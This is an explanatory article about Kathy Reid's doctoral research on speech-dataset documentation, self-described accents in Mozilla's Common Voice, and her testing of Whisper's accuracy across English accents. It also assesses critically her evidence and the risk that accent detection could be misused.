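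Reid has also described the arrival of foreign AI systems in Australia as "techno colonisation", naming OpenAI and Anthropic as companies bringing in technology that does not necessarily work in an Australian context. Accent is weak evidence for this, since Whisper handled Australian English well in her own test. An Indigenous name provides a stronger example. She says that for a long time Whisper transcribed "Eora nation", the Aboriginal nation that includes Sydney's Gadigal land, as "urination".

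She also worries about systems that recognise accents well. She has cited a paper about a Turkish government department that used immigrants' accents to work out where they had come from. She suggested that an Australian welfare agency's phone system could guess callers' education from their accents and treat them accordingly. Accent labels on recordings help researchers find out which speakers a recogniser works poorly for, but developers could use the same labels to build systems that detect accents for such purposes. Common Voice forbids users from identifying speakers in its dataset, but a system that only guesses where a caller grew up would not do that.

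## Doctoral research on speech datasets and accents

In her doctorate, Reid studied whether better dataset documentation could make speech technology work for more people. Dataset documentation describes what a dataset contains, how it was made and what it is for. When she announced her thesis defence, Reid (2026) called this documentation a "leverage point", a place where a small change can have a large effect on a system.

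A developer choosing recordings to train a speech recogniser for a hospital might see from the documentation of speakers' ages that hardly any are over 70. The developer could then look for more recordings of older people and check the error rate for that group. Without the documentation, the developer may discover the gap only when patients complain. Reid and her co-author Elizabeth Williams, also of the ANU School of Cybernetics, acknowledged that the benefit depends on developers acting on what they find.

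### What the documentation leaves out

For *Right the docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) interviewed 13 people who worked with speech data or something closely related, including academics, engineers and a data annotator. Ten were men, and eight lived in the United States or Australia. Reid and Williams then checked the documentation of nine public datasets for 41 elements, such as the licence, the number of speakers and information about accent.

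They sorted the interviewees into four food-themed roles. Chefs make a dataset to a specification, which may set the percentage of each accent or gender. Diners order data from commercial suppliers. Scavengers cannot afford commercial data, so they look for free datasets. Hoarders keep recordings that their business produces anyway, in case they prove useful. The idea came from an interviewee who had seen commercial data priced at tens of thousands of dollars and said that open-source developers were scavengers.

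Good documentation is especially important to scavengers because they cannot tell a supplier what to include. Eight of the nine datasets documented the speakers' gender, but only two documented accent, one documented age and one documented nationality. The figure for gender overstates how well it was documented, since two of the eight datasets gave it only in an accompanying academic paper and another had a single speaker. Common Voice documented both accent and age. Reid had a research partnership with Mozilla at the time. The paper disclosed the partnership, which did not fund the research.

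Only three datasets had a persistent identifier, a reference that still leads to the data after the data moves to another website. One interviewee had needed something like this when a university's IT staff told him to find somewhere else for the large datasets he had put on its server.

Another interviewee had worked with a popular dataset for some time before listening to it and realising that all the voices were North American, a fact stated clearly in the accompanying paper. Developers were unlikely to look there, so filling gaps in documentation would solve only part of the problem. Listening is also impractical for the largest collections. One interviewee mentioned 100,000 hours of audio, which would take more than 11 years to play without a break.

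Scattered documentation can mislead researchers too. *Right the docs* lists no accent or nationality information for VoxCeleb, a dataset of speech from YouTube. Reid and Williams say in their other 2023 paper that VoxCeleb has country labels such as "USA". They may have checked different files for each paper.

They proposed four remedies:

- All speech datasets could use the same documentation format. Reid and Williams welcomed a template that another team had published that year.
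- Software could fill in missing details by estimating speakers' age, gender and accent from their voices.
- Datasets could share categories for accent, language background and recording conditions. A developer could then gather the Scottish recordings from several datasets without first working out what each one meant by "Scottish".
- Journals and data platforms could insist on complete documentation. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and AI models, the datasheets were often blank, and the one for Common Voice lacked large sections.

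The proposal to use software is the most debatable. Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who developed datasheets for datasets, had cautioned against automating them because writing a datasheet should make a dataset's creators think about their choices. Reid and Williams also wanted creators to do that thinking, and proposed software for older datasets with inadequate documentation. They accepted that its estimates would be less accurate.

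Common Voice has since automated some of its documentation. Software produced the Swahili datasheet in Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*. The datasheet totals the gender labels that speakers gave themselves, with no guessing from their voices, and includes an invitation for readers to contribute more information.

The study was small. Reid and Williams found interviewees partly through professional networks, chose the nine datasets for variety and could not see companies' private data. They planned a questionnaire to test their findings on a larger group. They give good evidence that documentation is patchy, at least for these well-known datasets. They did not test the harder part of the thesis question, whether better documentation leads developers to build fairer speech recognisers.

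### How speakers describe their accents

Reid told the ANU School of Cybernetics that she should have stopped there and written up her PhD, but she had become fascinated by accents.

Accent bias occurs when listeners or machines systematically treat people worse because of their accent. In *Common Voice and Accent Choice* (2023), Reid and Williams cited research on how it affects juries' decisions and the careers of African-born nurses in the United States. Speech recognition can add to the problem by making more mistakes with some accents than others. Developers need recordings with accent labels to measure this difference.

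Those labels were scarce and inconsistent. Of the 12 open datasets that Reid and Williams examined, five had no accent information and none used a standard code for it. The available codes are also broad. "en-AU", for example, covers everyone who speaks English with an Australian accent, including migrants whose speech also reflects another language. Reid and Williams therefore wanted to see what people would write if they could describe their own accents.

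Common Voice made this possible by letting contributors describe their accents in their own words. At first, they could only choose an accent from a list. Reid and Williams wrote that Mozilla let people type their own descriptions from mid-2022. Mozilla Foundation's *Languages and Common Voice* dates a more flexible accent field to December 2021, so mid-2022 may be when the change reached the datasets. Reid said 2024 in her 2026 lecture, which cannot be right because she had published her analysis of the descriptions by then.

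The first version of the study, a preprint from February 2023, used the English recordings in version 11 of Common Voice. The recordings had 14,822 accent entries, which Reid and Williams reduced to 164 distinct accents. They merged different wordings of the same accent, such as about ten ways of writing "Midwestern United States", and split entries that contained several descriptions.

One contributor wrote "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent". RP is Received Pronunciation, the accent traditionally associated with educated speakers in England. Reid and Williams divided the entry into three parts:

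- "Indian", which they classed as geographic
- "Received Pronunciation", which they classed both as a named accent and as a register, a style of speech suited to a social situation
- "Tinge", which they classed as a description of an accent's strength

They then linked the three parts to show that all three came from the same person. They found 297 such links across the whole dataset and drew them as a network.

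The example also shows two weaknesses of the method. It counts "tinge" as one of the 164 accents, although "tinge" is not an accent, so the total is a count of descriptions. The links also have no direction, so the same three linked parts could describe either a slight RP influence on an Indian accent, which is what the contributor meant, or a slight Indian influence on an RP accent.

About two-thirds of the 164 descriptions were geographic, including 44 regions within countries, 42 countries and 10 cities. The share was similar, about 65%, among the descriptions that people wrote themselves, so the result was not simply because all 16 options on Mozilla's original list were geographic. Reid and Williams noted that the list may still have influenced contributors, who could see it when they typed their own descriptions.

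The other descriptions included details that a list of countries would leave out. Some people said they were not native speakers or had a mild accent. Others mentioned heavy consonants, or called their voice "sultry" or "sassy". Reid and Williams suggested Common Voice could ask separately about region, first language and strength of accent.

Reid and Williams were also surprised by how many people named a region larger than a country. Six contributors wrote "European", six "Slavic" and five "Eastern European". They speculated that some contributors might not want to identify with a particular country because of the region's history and current conflicts, but called the evidence weak. Reid was more confident in her lecture, where she said that people "often" described their accents by region and that this showed links between language, power and geopolitics. So few contributors are not enough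 to establish that, and some may have wanted to give less personal information.

Linguists who standardise such descriptions face the same trade-off between detail and usefulness. For *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (2023), a trained linguist changed "Scottish (Fife)" to "Scottish English" so that researchers could compare groups of speakers. The corpus's creators stressed that their labels were not definitive, because people disagree about accents and treat them as part of their identity. Merging labels gives each group more speakers, but it would hide any higher error rate a speech recogniser had for people from Fife.

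The paper appeared at the EAAMO '23 conference in Boston, according to the publication details Reid (2023) posted for Common Voice contributors in *Common Voice and accent choice*. The preprint's page headings instead name FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing held in Chicago in June 2023. The published paper analysed version 13 of the dataset instead of version 11 and repeated the analysis for Kiswahili, so the categories were of some use beyond English.

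In the 2026 lecture, Reid said she had reduced 15,000 descriptions to about 285 accents. She did not explain the increase from 164. She most likely analysed a later release with more typed descriptions, though she could also have changed how she split or merged them. The 15,000 probably refers to contributors' entries rather than distinct descriptions. Typed descriptions were uncommon in version 11, where even "Midwestern United States", one of the frequent ones, came from only 17 speakers.

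### Accent labels and accent detection

In the preprint, Reid and Williams warned that accent labels could also help people build accent detectors. They said police could use accent detection to pick out suspects, and that this was the main motive for a recent Turkish study. Call centres already used software to infer callers' emotions, and Reid and Williams thought the centres could easily start detecting accents too.

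Other researchers were already using Common Voice this way. In *CommonAccent* (2023), Zuluaga-Gomez, Ahmed and colleagues used it to build accent classifiers in several languages. They wanted to reduce recognition errors for people with accents, but the same classifiers could also sort callers by accent.

*Vox-Profile* (2025) went further by combining 11 English datasets under one set of accent labels to train and test accent classifiers. The labels are close to the shared categories that *Right the docs* called for, but they are coarse, with Asian accents grouped into East, South and Southeast Asia. Malaysian, Singaporean and Thai speakers would presumably share a label, so a developer could not use it to tell which group a recogniser worked worst for.

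Reid and Williams judged, on utilitarian grounds, that the benefit of better tests for bias outweighed the danger of possible misuse. They also pointed out that Common Voice tells contributors what their recordings are for and lets them choose their own labels, whereas volunteers who recorded audiobooks for another project later found their voices in a speech dataset without their consent.

The consent argument applies to the contributors, who are not the people most at risk. Someone whose accent affects how a welfare agency treats their call may never have heard of Common Voice. The utilitarian argument is also hard to assess, because Reid and Williams said nobody had yet shown conclusively that their categories helped developers reduce bias.

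A better defence is that other people could, and did, build accent detectors without Reid's categories. Keeping the categories private would have made bias harder to measure while barely slowing those projects. But this defence is weaker for the proposal in *Right the docs* to fill in missing accent labels with software, because that would require building an accent detector. Reid and Williams acknowledged the risk in that paper too, but still thought such tools should be available when a dataset's documentation was inadequate.

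### Testing Whisper by accent

OpenAI released Whisper while Reid was working on her doctorate. She said OpenAI had tested how well Whisper handled different languages but not particular accents, so she tested it on the Common Voice English recordings she had labelled by accent.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues counted four datasets designed to represent several accents among the 13 that OpenAI used to test Whisper in English. But an average over such a dataset can hide a poor result for one accent, so a test like Reid's is useful.

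She reported that Whisper did very well with Australian English and even better with New Zealand English. It did badly with Scottish English and many Asian accents, and she said it failed "abysmally" with Malaysian, Singaporean and Thai ones. She gave these results in an interview and a lecture, without word error rates or numbers of speakers, so readers cannot tell how large the differences were or whether a few unusual speakers or poor microphones affected them. She also did not say which version of Whisper she used. It comes in several sizes, and the larger ones are generally more accurate.

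Her result for Scottish English fits earlier evidence. *Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) cites work by Rachael Tatman, who found in 2017 that speech recognition made more mistakes with Scottish speakers than with speakers from California or New Zealand. That was five years before OpenAI released Whisper, so the weakness is not unique to that system.

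*Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR*, a study in *JASA Express Letters*, found that Whisper recognised American English better than British or Australian English, and native accents better than non-native ones. This does not contradict Reid, because Whisper could do "very well" with Australian speakers and still do better with Americans, but her description leaves out that difference. The study also found that Whisper was more accurate with people reading aloud than with conversation. Common Voice's English recordings were of people reading, so Reid's test may overstate how accurate Whisper would be in a meeting or on a phone call.

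### Why some accents do worse

Reid speculated that Whisper's training data contained little Scottish-accented or Asian-accented English. She said she could not be sure, because OpenAI has disclosed little about where the data came from. The explanation is plausible, since speech recognisers tend to do better with voices like those in their training data, but she inferred it from Whisper's errors.

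The problems with some of the accents may have other explanations. *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR* found that error rates were related to speakers' first languages and to how well they spoke English, which might partly explain the problem with Thai speakers. It would not explain the problem with Scottish speakers, most of whom grew up speaking English. A shortage of training data is a more natural explanation for them, though some pronunciations might also be harder to recognise.

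Her explanation of the caption that turned "Canberrans" into "Ken Behrens" is a similar inference, and the caption is weak evidence about Whisper or accents. It appeared in 2021, before Whisper's release. The software got the sounds nearly right but chose the wrong words, so it may have handled the speaker's accent and given the word "Canberrans" too low a probability. More recordings of Australians would fix that only if some included the word.

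If OpenAI published how many hours of each accent Whisper was trained on, researchers could compare those figures with the error rates to help determine whether Scottish speakers needed more recordings or a different solution. The lack of this documentation supports Reid's thesis more strongly than the gaps in the nine public datasets do, because it prevents anyone outside the company from checking the cause of a known fault.

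One objection is that differences in accuracy between accents will soon disappear as newer recognisers learn from much more speech. Metzger and colleagues tested this on 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, including three versions of Whisper. They used eight sets of English recordings and compared each system's error rate for a standard American or British accent with its rate for the accent that systems recognised least accurately in that set.

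The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 points, or roughly one extra mistake in every four words, for Vietnamese-accented English. The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those two, it widened again with the latest systems, and the gap for the newest system, from November 2025, was about the average for the whole period.

Metzger and colleagues used the hardest accent in each set, so most speakers with a non-standard accent would see a smaller gap. Sixteen systems are also too few to detect a slow improvement reliably, and they came from companies and universities with different aims. Even so, the results count against simply waiting for larger models. The developers' own tests may partly explain the results. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations they reported for these systems used datasets designed to include a variety of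 accents, so a new model could get much worse for some speakers without its developers noticing.

### The degree

Reid defended her thesis on 27 January 2026, after six years of work. Three days later, she wrote on Mastodon that she had only minor corrections to make before the PhD was official. At her lecture on 18 March, she said she had recently completed the PhD.

State Library Victoria still called her a PhD candidate at the 3A Institute on the lecture's page in *SLV LAB Conversations* (2026). The library had probably reused an old biography, since the institute had changed its name years earlier. Reid's own statements are better evidence that she has finished the work, but neither gives a date on which ANU conferred the degree.
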